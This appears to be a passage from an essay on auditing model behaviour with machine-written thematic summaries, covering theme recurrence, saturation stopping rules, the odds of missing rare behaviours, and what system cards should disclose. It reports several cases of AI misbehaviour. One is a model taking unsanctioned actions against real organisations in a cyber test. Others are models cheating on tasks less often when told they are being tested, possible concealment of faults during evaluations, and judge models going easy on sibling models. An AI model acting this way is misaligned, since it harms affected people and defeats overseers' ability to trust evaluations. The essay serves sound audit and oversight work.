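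Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At 0.62, if each run lists five themes, about two of them return in the next run. The themes that returned looked very stable. Fable's matched themes always kept the same order, and their counts differed by only about 12%. Reporting only those figures would be misleading, because they leave out the themes that disappeared.

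Bagal and colleagues also tested how much the matching threshold affected churn, using a second set of runs by Fable. Churn was 0.36 at a threshold of 0.76, 0.55 at their usual threshold and 0.81 at 0.90, so more than a third of the themes did not return even at the loosest threshold.

Giving the model more records did not reduce churn. Fable's churn was 0.55 with 100 records, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.73 with 5,000, although the last figure is very uncertain because only three runs per question produced valid answers. Splitting 1,000 records into ten batches and merging the results, much as Anthropic does in its summaries of summaries, didn't reduce churn either. With Claude Opus 4.8, churn was 0.84 for the batches and 0.77 for a single reading.

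Results varied much less between runs when the list of themes was fixed. Bagal and colleagues tested their own production system, in which the themes and the labels on each record exist before anyone asks a question. Churn fell to 0.10, and the counts for matched themes were identical in every pair of runs. The researchers acknowledge that rebuilding the list might bring the instability back. An auditor can make later counts repeatable in the same way, by turning themes into a codebook once they have been found, but those counts can't reveal a change that the codebook doesn't cover.

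Themes could change less than this between repeated comparisons of two models. Asking for the top few complaints means choosing between items of similar importance, whereas a large change in behaviour may be hard to miss. No published study seems to have measured how much themes change when such comparisons are repeated.

### Stable scores and changing hypotheses

Pope and colleagues come closest to checking which themes return. They describe their method as highly reproducible. They ran it three times on each of three changed models, with 200 hypotheses per model in each run, and calculated how much of the variance in the resulting 1,800 AUCs each factor explained. The choice of changed model explained 36.6% of the variance, and the run explained 0.02%. The average AUCs for the three runs were 0.592, 0.589 and 0.594.

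These figures show that the average score is stable, but not that the same themes return. An AUC measures how well a hypothesis separates two models, whatever the hypothesis is about. If one run found changes in honesty and the next found changes in political views, both sets of hypotheses could still average 0.59. The run would then explain none of the variance in AUC, even though no theme had returned. Pope and colleagues note that "each run produces unique hypotheses".

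Their persona experiments are better evidence because the content had to match. The planted persona explained 81.5% of the variance in the share of prompt groups that produced a match, while the run explained 0.7%. Strong planted changes therefore seem to return when the analysis is repeated.

Results vary more between runs when the change in behaviour is weaker. For the fact-edited model on the Persona prompts, an average of 41 of the 135 hypotheses passed, with a standard deviation of 12. For the reasoning-trained model, the average was 108 and the standard deviation only 2.5. When a change is slight, many hypotheses score close to the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off. The cut-off also loosens as more hypotheses pass, so a small shift in scores can add or remove a whole group. The hypothesis about escaping a sandbox, with an AUC of 0.58, only just passed and could easily fail in another run.

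Pope and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated the validation with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and with GPT-5 nano as the judge instead of Qwen.

| Changed model | Accepted with Qwen | With Gemini | With GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-trained | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Fact-edited | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The figures are averages over the three prompt banks. All three judges ranked the changed models in the same order, but about half of the fact-edited model's accepted hypotheses depended on using Qwen as the judge. Those hypotheses may still be true, because both replacement judges were worse at separating the fact-edited model from its base and may have missed real differences.

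Pope and colleagues also compared the top fifth of hypotheses under each judge. The Jaccard index between Qwen's list and a replacement's ranged from 0.18 to 0.67. For the fact-edited model on the Persona prompts it was 0.35, meaning the lists shared 14 of their top 27 hypotheses. Two random lists would share about five, so the judges agree to some extent, but changing the judge would still remove almost half the evidence for a summary based on the top hypotheses. The two replacement judges have the same overlap with Qwen in seven of nine comparisons. This is unsurprising for TruthfulQA, where each list has three hypotheses and only four values are possible, but for the longer Persona lists it is either a coincidence or an error and needs checking.

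None of these comparisons covers the themes, and the published theme tables all come from one run. Testing whether the themes return would take little work. Someone could give GPT-5 the released hypotheses from the other two runs, with the same instructions, and match the themes across all three runs. Summarising the first run's hypotheses several times would also show how much variation comes from the summarising step alone.

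### A protocol for repeated runs

1. Set aside prompts for testing the themes, and keep them out of every run.
2. Run the whole pipeline ten times with the same settings, using fresh outputs and a new seed each time. Then do a few runs with reworded instructions, a different judge and an analyst model from another company.
3. Split all the themes into single claims, remove the run numbers and shuffle them. Add some claims from an unrelated comparison as decoys.
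4. Have two people group the claims independently, without knowing which run each came from.
5. For each theme, publish the number of runs in which it appeared, separately for each kind of repetition.
6. Test every theme that could affect a decision on the prompts set aside, however rarely it appeared.

Ten runs is a compromise between certainty and cost. At 95% confidence, a theme that appears in three out of three runs could have a true recurrence rate as low as 29%. If it appears in ten out of ten, the lower limit is 69%. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) also used ten runs and calls repetition a minimum standard. In one of its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa with human labels varied from 0.36 to 0.47 between runs with the same settings, so a single run could have made the model look noticeably better or worse. Pope and colleagues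 paid about nine cents per hypothesis in model fees, so ten runs of 200 hypotheses would cost a modest $180 or so, plus the computing needed to generate the outputs.

The people who match the claims need a rule, such as treating two claims as the same if the same outputs would count for and against both. This separates claims that point in opposite directions, and a claim about all prompts from a claim about medical ones. Matching will still be imperfect, as it was when two people matched hypotheses to personas for Pope and colleagues. The auditor should therefore publish how often the two people matching the claims agreed, how many decoys they matched to real themes, and how often themes recurred under both a strict and a loose grouping. The auditor can also check the matches by grouping claims by the judge's scores, as Pope and colleagues did to shorten their list of hypotheses. This check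 doesn't depend on wording, but it would also pair different behaviours that usually occur together.

Reporting how often each theme recurs is more useful than reporting an average, because the pattern can suggest a cause. A theme that appears in ten runs with GPT-5 and in none with another company's model may reflect GPT-5's tendency to report that theme, or the other model's tendency to miss it. A theme that disappears when the instructions change may have come from a phrase in the original instructions. Recurrence measures how easily an analysis finds a theme, so a theme that recurs may still be false.

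For the same reason, auditors shouldn't reject a theme just because few runs report it. Jain and colleagues drop any theme that appears in fewer than half the runs. That rule would remove many themes that arise from chance in sampling, but also the rare behaviours that matter most in a safety audit. Suppose one reply in 1,000 explains how to get around monitoring, and the analyst model reads 200 of the changed model's outputs in each run. Only 18% of runs will include such a reply. Even an analyst that never overlooked one would report the theme in about two runs out of ten on average, and the rule would discard it 98% of the time. A pooled list from all ten runs would contain it 86% of the time, and the auditor could then test for it directly with new prompts about monitoring.

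## Deciding whether enough outputs have been read

Ten runs are more likely than one to catch a rare behaviour, mainly because the analyst model reads ten times as many outputs. An auditor could keep adding runs indefinitely, so they need a rule for stopping. Interview researchers have the same problem, and many stop at saturation, the point at which further material yields no new codes or no new understanding of existing ones. This works fairly well for common patterns but can give false confidence about rare ones.

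### From grounded theory to twelve interviews

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced saturation in 1967 as part of grounded theory, a method for building sociological theories from interviews and other texts. Researchers using the method analyse each interview before choosing whom to interview next, and look for people whose accounts might extend the theory. They reach saturation, and stop, when new cases add nothing to the theory's categories. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) describes how researchers in other traditions adopted this stopping point, often without deliberately seeking out such people. It cites a review of 18 articles in one journal that mentioned saturation, 15 of which claimed to have reached it but left unclear how.

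Funders and ethics committees usually want to know how many interviews a study will need before it begins. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tried to answer this in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*. They coded 60 interviews about how openly women discuss sex, 30 from Ghana and then 30 from Nigeria, and recorded when each code first appeared. The Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, 80 of them (73%) in the first six interviews and 100 (92%) in the first twelve. The Nigerian interviews added only five more. Many later studies cite twelve interviews as enough, but two conditions made it easier for new codes to run out early in this study: the women had a lot in common, and the interviewers asked them all the same questions in the same order.

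The totals don't show that rare codes took longer to find than common ones, which matters for audits. When Guest and colleagues sorted the codes by how many interviews each appeared in, the first six interviews contained 94% of the most common codes but only 62% of the least common. After twelve interviews, 18% of the least common codes were still missing. The calculation also leaves out any code that appeared in none of the 60 interviews.

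*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024) found a similar pattern in five studies of 30 to 70 interviews each. Researchers had found 90% of the codes by interview 15 to 23, depending on the study, but the last new codes appeared in the final interview or close to it. More interviews would probably have produced more codes.

### Finding a code and understanding it

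Hennink and colleagues analysed 25 interviews with HIV patients at a clinic for US veterans. They created 45 codes, more than half from the first interview and 91% by the ninth. They call this code saturation. They then traced nine of the codes through all the interviews and noted each new aspect, such as another reason for telling or not telling people about the diagnosis. A code reached meaning saturation when no further aspects appeared.

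Concrete codes, such as "time" (spent travelling or waiting), reached meaning saturation by the ninth interview. Several conceptual codes needed 16 to 24 interviews, and "responsibility for health" was still gaining new aspects in the last interview.

The same gap probably exists in model outputs. The code "accepts oversight" might appear in the first batch, but an auditor may need to read many more replies to learn that the model accepts oversight only from its developer, or only when it takes little time. A summary based on the first batch would have the right heading but a misleading description.

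### A stopping rule with numbers

Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, turned saturation into a calculation with three settings:

- **Base size** is the number of interviews that provide the starting list of themes.
- **Run length** is the number of later interviews that the researcher checks at a time.
- **New-information threshold** is the largest share of new themes, relative to the base, that still counts as saturation.

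Their example uses a base of four, a run length of two and a threshold of 5%.

| Interview | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New themes | 17 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first four interviews give 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven (19% of the first 37), so the researcher continues. Interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%), which is below the threshold. The researcher reports saturation at "6+2" interviews, where the 2 stands for the two interviews that confirmed it.

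The rule is easy to apply, and readers can see how strict it was. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* (2026) used it for interviews about Australian aged care homes. The number of new codes fell from 22 in the first family carer's interview to none by the fifth.

But an analysis can pass the rule and still miss many themes. Guest, Namey and Chen took three real sets of interviews, drew 10,000 random samples from each and applied the rule. Depending on the dataset and the settings, samples that met the 5% threshold typically contained 62% to 83% of the codes in the full set. With a threshold of zero, the range was still only 69% to 90%.

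To use the rule on model outputs, an auditor should count in batches of perhaps 100 replies, because one reply contains far less than an hour-long interview. The batches also need to be in random order. If a file lists the outputs by subject, the auditor could meet the threshold after several batches about cooking, just before reaching the first batch about medicine.

### Whether meaning can run out

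Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject this use of saturation for reflexive analysis because it assumes that meaning lies in the text, where a researcher can eventually find all of it. They argue that analysts make meaning by interpreting the text, so a new reading is always possible and the decision to stop is a judgement. They also suspect that early saturation often results from coarse coding. If a study takes its themes from its interview questions, later interviews can hardly add new ones.

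The suspicion about coarse coding applies directly to model comparisons. An analyst who used the ready-made Persona categories as headings would soon stop finding new ones, and could then report saturation without having learned anything beyond what the prompts had already determined.

The argument about meaning is weaker for an audit that counts behaviours. Braun and Clarke accept that saturation fits the coding reliability approach, and a team that never stops revising its codebook cannot produce a final count. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a modest version of the rule. The researchers stopped when a full batch of transcripts gave them no reason to add, merge or redefine a code. They present this as a way to decide when the codebook is finished, and do not claim that the material contains no further distinctions.

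To avoid codes with a single member, that study added a code only if at least three prompts in the same batch needed it. This rule would be dangerous in an audit. With batches of 200 replies, a behaviour that occurs in one reply per 1,000 would meet the condition in about one batch in 900. Auditors should add a code for a serious behaviour the first time it appears.

### When a language model does the coding

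A person who has coded 30 interviews remembers most of the labels they have used. A language model that codes each text separately does not, so it may give old ideas new names. De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, proposed a way to measure saturation in this situation. They had GPT-3.5 write about 15 codes for each interview. The same model then compared each new code with the list so far and decided whether it expressed an idea already there. Their measure is:

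saturation ratio = unique codes / total codes

The ratio is near 1 when almost every code is new and near 0 when almost every code is a repeat. Ten interviews with data science teachers gave 53 unique codes out of 135, a ratio of 0.39. Thirty-nine interviews with software engineers gave 66 unique codes out of 534, a ratio of 0.12, which De Paoli and Mathis interpret as stronger saturation.

The ratio is a poor stopping rule because it averages over the whole analysis, while an auditor needs to know whether new codes are still appearing. In the larger set, the number of unique codes grew roughly linearly, by an average of 1.7 per interview, and never clearly levelled off.

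De Paoli and Mathis suggest that 39 interviews barely begin to exhaust the possible codes, because there may be hundreds of them. But if 500 codes were equally likely, 534 draws would produce about 330 different ones, not 66. A better explanation is that some codes are common and many are rare, or that the model often counted repeated codes as new.

The model could produce the straight line just by failing to recognise repeats. Suppose the interviews contained only 20 distinct codes, and the model wrongly treated 9% of the 514 repeats as new. The list would grow by about one false code per interview and finish at 66. De Paoli and Mathis checked the list with an embedding model and found no two codes with a similarity of 1. That rules out exact copies, but two wordings of the same idea would score below 1.

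The opposite error, merging codes that are different, makes an analysis look more complete than it is. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of wrongly matching a new code to any one entry on the list. With 10 entries, it will wrongly reject about 10% of new codes as duplicates, and with 60 entries about 45%. The curve will flatten as the list gets longer, even if new ideas keep appearing in the outputs at the same rate.

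Broad codes can also make saturation appear early. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), two versions of a language model reached saturation within 10 to 20 transcripts and produced 22 detailed codes. A human researcher working from the same material produced 65 codes and needed all 99 transcripts to reach saturation on some topics. The models probably reached saturation early because their codes were broader.

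An auditor can measure both kinds of error by inserting test codes into the process. Some should be rewordings of existing codes, which the model should merge, and others should be invented codes, which it should keep separate. People can also review a sample of real mergers. De Paoli has since developed a version in which the model can give a reason for each merger.

A single pass through the texts is hard to interpret. *Big Meaning* (2025) criticises De Paoli and Mathis for not using a bootstrap, because differences between documents add so much noise to the curve. Resampling the outputs many times and averaging the results would show whether the curve really flattens or whether the single pass happened to end on outputs that added little new.

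### The chance of missing a rare behaviour

*(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) reports simulations in which the sample size needed for saturation depended more on the average chance of observing a code than on the number of codes. In a safety audit, the most important codes may be the least likely to appear.

If a behaviour occurs independently in a share p of outputs, the chance that n outputs contain no instance of it is:

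chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of outputs with the behaviour | Missed in 20 outputs | Missed in 200 | Missed in 1,000 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 50% | 0.1% | almost never | 87 |
| 1% | 82% | 13% | almost never | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 29,956 |

The first row is the rate of harmful advice from the Qwen model trained on risky financial tips. For rates p below a few percent, the last column is close to 3/p.

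A saturation rule is unlikely to catch the rare behaviours in the lower rows. Suppose an auditor stops when two batches of 100 outputs in a row add no new code. If the auditor has not yet seen a 1-in-1,000 behaviour, there is an 82% chance that those 200 outputs don't contain it either. Yet a model that answers a million prompts a day would show that behaviour about 1,000 times daily.

An auditor can base saturation on probability by drawing prompts at random and choosing the lowest rate worth catching, without knowing a theme's true rate. Guest and colleagues argued against this approach in their 2020 paper because interviewees are rarely a random sample and nobody knows in advance how common a theme will be, but neither objection is a serious obstacle here.

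The table assumes that the analyst notices the behaviour whenever it appears, which is optimistic. In one run of Pope and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 reads 4,000 of the changed model's outputs, which would include at least one instance of a 1-in-1,000 behaviour 98% of the time. But GPT-5 writes only one hypothesis for every 20 outputs, and a single odd output is unlikely to feature in that hypothesis. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines typical outputs and may miss rare failures. A judge that checks every output against a list of serious behaviours would do better, though if it recognised only half the instances, the auditor would need twice as many outputs for the same chance of detection.

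### Estimating how many codes remain unseen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. Two of their methods also work for codes. Both use the number of codes that have appeared only once, because a large number suggests that many other codes have not been seen yet.

The first is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a label is one application of a code to an output, then:

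chance that the next label is a new code ≈ codes seen once / labels so far

The second, Chao1, is named after the statistician Anne Chao and estimates the number of missing codes:

unseen codes ≈ (codes seen once)² / (2 × codes seen twice)

Suppose an analyst has applied 400 labels using 30 different codes, of which 10 appeared once and 5 appeared twice. Chao1 gives 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 unseen codes, so a quarter of the estimated 40 codes may be missing. The Good-Turing estimate of their share of labels is only 10/400, or 2.5%.

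Both estimates assume that the labels come from a random sample and that the coder recognises a repeat. The second assumption can easily fail when a language model does the coding. If five of the ten codes seen once are only rewordings of common ones, merging them leaves 25 codes and lowers the estimated total to 27.5. If the model wrongly merges all ten into common codes, 20 codes remain, none of them seen once, and both formulas imply that nothing is missing.

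Chao1 also gives a minimum. A hundred further behaviours that each occur once in a million outputs would hardly change the estimate, because almost none of them would appear in the sample. Neither formula helps predict whether a missing code is a verbal tic or a willingness to deceive. The auditor should calculate both estimates separately for each model, because the changed model may still be producing new codes after the base model has stopped.

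An auditor could start by reading enough outputs to catch a code that occurs at the lowest rate that matters, and continue until new batches no longer change the codebook. The auditor would then read a fresh random sample of a size chosen in advance. If 300 fresh outputs contain no new code, the auditor can be 95% confident that new codes occur in less than 1% of outputs. The last batches before the fresh sample can't support the same conclusion, because the auditor stopped when they left the codebook unchanged.

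### Behaviour that the prompts never elicit

In all these calculations, p is the rate of a behaviour on the prompts the auditor used. If none of those prompts elicits the behaviour, p is zero and the auditor will miss it, however many outputs they read.

That is roughly why Kempf and colleagues missed the Gemma model's assumption that its user was a woman. Their prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and reading the replies more carefully would not have helped. They think access to the model's internal activity might have helped.

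The Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Nearly all the accepted hypotheses about it came from BOLD prompts and none came from Persona prompts, even though GPT-5 read 1,000 outputs per run on BOLD and 2,700 on Persona. BOLD prompts call for facts about named people and things, which is close to what the training had removed. An auditor who used only Persona could have read until saturation and reported in good faith that the training had no side effects.

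For a fixed number of outputs, using more prompts is usually better than collecting more replies to each one. Suppose one prompt in 500 triggers a behaviour, and does so in half of its replies. If an auditor collects one reply to each of 1,000 random prompts, the chance of missing the behaviour is 37%. If the auditor instead collects 20 replies to each of 50 random prompts, the total is the same but the chance of missing it is 90%.

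Choosing prompts on a subject of concern helps even more. Suppose 1% of a prompt bank is about monitoring, and the changed model explains how to evade it in 10% of its replies to those prompts and nowhere else. The auditor would need about 3,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing an instance, but only 29 if all the prompts were about monitoring. Pope and colleagues propose a pipeline that moves towards prompts where the two models differ most. But outputs chosen in this way are not a random sample, so the auditor can't use them to estimate overall rates or unseen codes.

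Interview researchers sometimes check saturation by moving to a second group of people. The Nigerian women added five codes to the Ghanaian list, and Hennink and colleagues' second group of patients added one. An auditor can do the same with a new prompt bank. If it produces several new themes, as BOLD did after Persona, the earlier saturation applied only to the first bank.

### Prompts that look like tests

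A behaviour can also stay hidden because the changed model responds differently when a prompt looks like a test. The behaviour may then be rarer in the audit than in ordinary use, and a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. If the intervention made the model better at recognising tests, the summary may report an improvement over the original model that disappears after release.

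The Persona prompts read like a questionnaire, so a model can probably recognise them easily as a test. Real users' requests, or tasks with realistic files and tools, should be harder to recognise, though an auditor can't be sure that a model will treat them as real. An auditor can repeat part of the comparison with such material and see which themes remain. If the changed model approves of human supervision on the Persona prompts but avoids it in realistic tasks, the safety team should not treat the Persona result as reassurance, whatever caused the difference. The model may have recognised the test, but other explanations are possible.

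## Publishing a summary in an audit or safety report

An auditor who suspects that a model has recognised a test can write new prompts and run them. Readers of the published result can't, so they depend on what the developer discloses. Many such results appear in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities and safety tests. Others appear in a risk report, in which the developer explains how likely it thinks its models are to cause serious harm, and why.

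Public announcements give findings in much shorter form. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, it gave the main alignment result in one sentence, saying that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The details were in the system card.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the same model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. The two results are compatible, because the overall level of misbehaviour can be low even if one kind of task goes wrong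 in a fifth of runs, but readers could not have guessed the second result from the word "low".

### What a developer can disclose about machine reading

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of a model's work, in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR.

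The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. People could not have reviewed that many transcripts by hand, since at one minute each they would take one person about 77 working years.

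This account names the reviewer, gives the size of each stage and reports how the search did on known cases. The result on known cases is weak evidence, since a search that catches only 40% of incidents would still find all four about once in 40 attempts. Reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts wouldn't help much either. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts. Planting realistic invented incidents among the transcripts would better measure how many the search misses.

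System cards also report scores that a judge gives to a model's transcripts. According to the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested, where 6 or more meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

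The card defines the scores, so readers can tell what the 43% is meant to measure. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Someone deciding whether to trust a clean audit needs that estimate more than the 43%.

Smaller errors can matter too. Anthropic had to remove a quotation from the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it came from Claude Opus 4.6. In a comparison of those two models, the same error would have attributed evidence to the wrong model. Readers know about the error because the card includes a list of corrections, as any published summary should.

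### What the rules ask for, and what outside assessors can see

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter includes general requirements that evaluations of the most capable models have internal validity (the result is true of the test itself), external validity (the result is a guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can get the same result). For a thematic summary, tests on held-out outputs would support internal validity, realistic prompts would support external validity, and repeated runs would support reproducibility.

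A system card may also mention outside testing. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that external testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about how far the model can speed up AI research. The value of such a statement depends on what the testers saw. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests itself.

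It also matters who can edit and approve the text. METR (2026) drafted its summary of Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR also identifies the snapshot it tested, which a later report calls "Model 3 Early". It directs readers to that report because it draws on much more internal information. Any comparison needs to identify the snapshot, since a developer may keep training a model after the outside test.

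In another case, METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. They say Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover that a quotation is misleading or that a judge missed half the cases.

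They expected the terms to change. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. With employee-like access, an assessor could in principle draw a new sample of transcripts and redo a summary from the beginning. That would give far stronger evidence than reviewing the finished text.

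### A misaligned model might produce the same report

If a summary's quotations are real, the judge's decisions match people's, and the same themes appear in every run, the summary has passed every check and describes the transcripts accurately. It doesn't show that the model is aligned, because a misaligned model that recognised the tests and behaved well until they were over could have produced the same transcripts.

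Critics raised this objection to the system card for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A researcher who co-wrote its alignment assessment replied, in a personal capacity, that the assessment was never meant as a safety case (an argument that a system is safe enough to use). Such a case would have rested mainly on the model's limited capabilities, since it could not have caused a catastrophe even if it had tried. The researcher also thought that Opus 4 could not fake good behaviour without showing signs of it in its written reasoning.

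The critics suspected that Anthropic had trained the model until it passed a fixed set of tests. The co-author answered that the assessment had relied mostly on automated searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, but conceded that developers could likewise adjust a model until their best searches found nothing, and that the model might still misbehave where nobody had searched.

The argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cited the alignment assessment as one of several grounds for claiming that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The report argues separately that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than Anthropic believes. A summary of behaviour used to support such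 an argument has to meet a higher standard than one that only describes what auditors found.

A small experiment shows how a model's awareness of being tested can distort a comparison between two versions of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

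| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

An auditor who included the line in every prompt would report twice as large an improvement as one who left it out. Both summaries would accurately describe their own transcripts. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. The line might also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated on a flawed task from an existing coding benchmark, which suggests that its good behaviour elsewhere was not a general habit.

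The possibility that a model is hiding its faults during a test mainly casts doubt on reassuring results. Such a model has an obvious reason to behave well and usually none to behave badly, so a summary that reports deception is still worth investigating. For a reassuring result, the developer should run the comparison with and without signs of a test and publish both results. It should also give separate evidence that the model couldn't keep hiding its faults. Neither step would rule out concealment by a sufficiently capable model.

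### When a model reads its sibling's transcripts

Anthropic used Claude to review transcripts of other Claude models, and the Risk Report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A developer's own model may be one of the best available for this work, and confidential transcripts don't have to leave the company. But the company that wants to release a model then also supplies the reviewing model, chooses the prompts and decides which findings to publish.

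The simplest worry is that a model favours models from its own family. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably did, but for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

This result offers limited reassurance because the test measured only the effect of the name. An auditor who removes the name still can't remove the habits that two models share from their training. A judge might fail to flag a misleading answer because it would have answered the same way, as GPT-4o may have done with ChatGPT's made-up facts.

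Habits that a judge shares with the models it grades can distort some claims more than others. Suppose two Claude models mislead users in 4% of conversations, and a Claude judge misses half the cases for both. The judge will report 2% for each. A summary could correctly say that the two models are similar, but a claim that the rate is low would rely on a figure half the true one. The announcement of Mythos 5 made both kinds of claim, and this sort of error would undermine only the claim that the rate is low.

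To check whether a judge is more lenient towards a sibling model, an auditor could mix the sibling's transcripts with those of another company's model and compare the judge's labels with people's on a sample from each. If the judge flags 90% of the other model's misleading answers but only 70% of its sibling's, the developer should correct the figures or change the judge. Planted cases would help to detect a judge that deliberately fails to flag its sibling's misleading answers, provided that the judge can't tell planted cases from real ones.

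Using another company's model as the judge reduces the commercial conflict of interest, though language models from different companies still share many errors. A review by a model from the same developer can also be useful if people can check each point. For example, outsiders learn very little if Claude merely agrees with a risk report, but if it points out that two pages contradict each other, anyone can check those pages.

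### A graded standard

The evidence required by the proposed standard below depends on how people will use the summary, because requiring the same evidence for every summary would be wasteful. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

| Use | Requirement | Evidence to publish | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead for further work | Traceable quotations | A link from each theme to full outputs, with the prompt and exact model version | A quotation comes from the wrong model, or means something else in context |
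| | Stated sample | How the auditor chose the prompts or transcripts, how many the analyst model read, and what the auditor left out | The search skips a whole set of transcripts and nobody notices |
| Published comparison | Tested themes | For each claim, its rate in both models on unused prompts, with intervals | The hypotheses pass their tests, but nobody tests the theme |
| | Validated judge | The judge's labels against people's, separately for each model, including outputs that the judge didn't flag | The judge misses more cases in one model than in the other |
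| | Recurrence | The number of runs and analyst models that produced each theme | The developer publishes the most striking of several runs |
| Support for a release decision | Independent repetition | A report by a team with its own prompts and analyst model, and the terms under which it worked | Outsiders review the developer's text but never see the outputs |
| | Detection limits | The lowest rate that the sample would probably reveal, and results with and without signs of a test | "We found no deception" rests on too few relevant outputs |
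| | Human reading | Who read which outputs, how they chose them, and what they changed as a result | People skim the flagged cases, or read only the summary |

A lead needs the least evidence because somebody will test it before acting on it. Pope and colleagues give examples of this use for the model with ten edited facts. A developer who learned that the model drifts off topic might add training on staying relevant, and one who learned that it turns replies into questionnaires might add examples of ordinary formats. A false lead would waste some of the developer's time, but a quick look at the quoted outputs would often expose it, so even a lead needs quotations that people can trace.

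Once a comparison is public, other people will repeat it without checking the outputs. They will usually quote the theme, so the theme itself has to pass a test. They will also assume that it describes the models and not a chance result of one run, so it normally has to recur across runs as well. The publication can still include a rare theme that passes its own test, with a note that most runs did not produce it.

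Anthropic's incident search gives one reason to have an outside team repeat the analysis. The company found the missing transcripts because it was preparing to hand material to an outside group, before that group had analysed any of it. Explaining a dataset to someone else can reveal that part of it is missing. An outside team with its own prompts might also find behaviours that the developer's prompts never bring out.

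Human reviewers need enough time to read the runs closely. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the explanations misdescribed the solutions. The numbers they gave were slightly different from the ones in the code, and the difference was large enough to matter. Reviewers who read only the explanations would have wrongly overruled the grader.

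A developer who uses a summary to support a release should also state in advance what result would change the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar problem with the biological risk tests in the Mythos 5.2 card. The scores had risen but not crossed a threshold, and he asked what score would have crossed it. Themes are even easier to play down after the fact, because almost any finding can be made to sound either minor or alarming. A team could decide beforehand, for example, to delay release if the changed model avoids monitoring in more than one in 1,000 realistic tasks.

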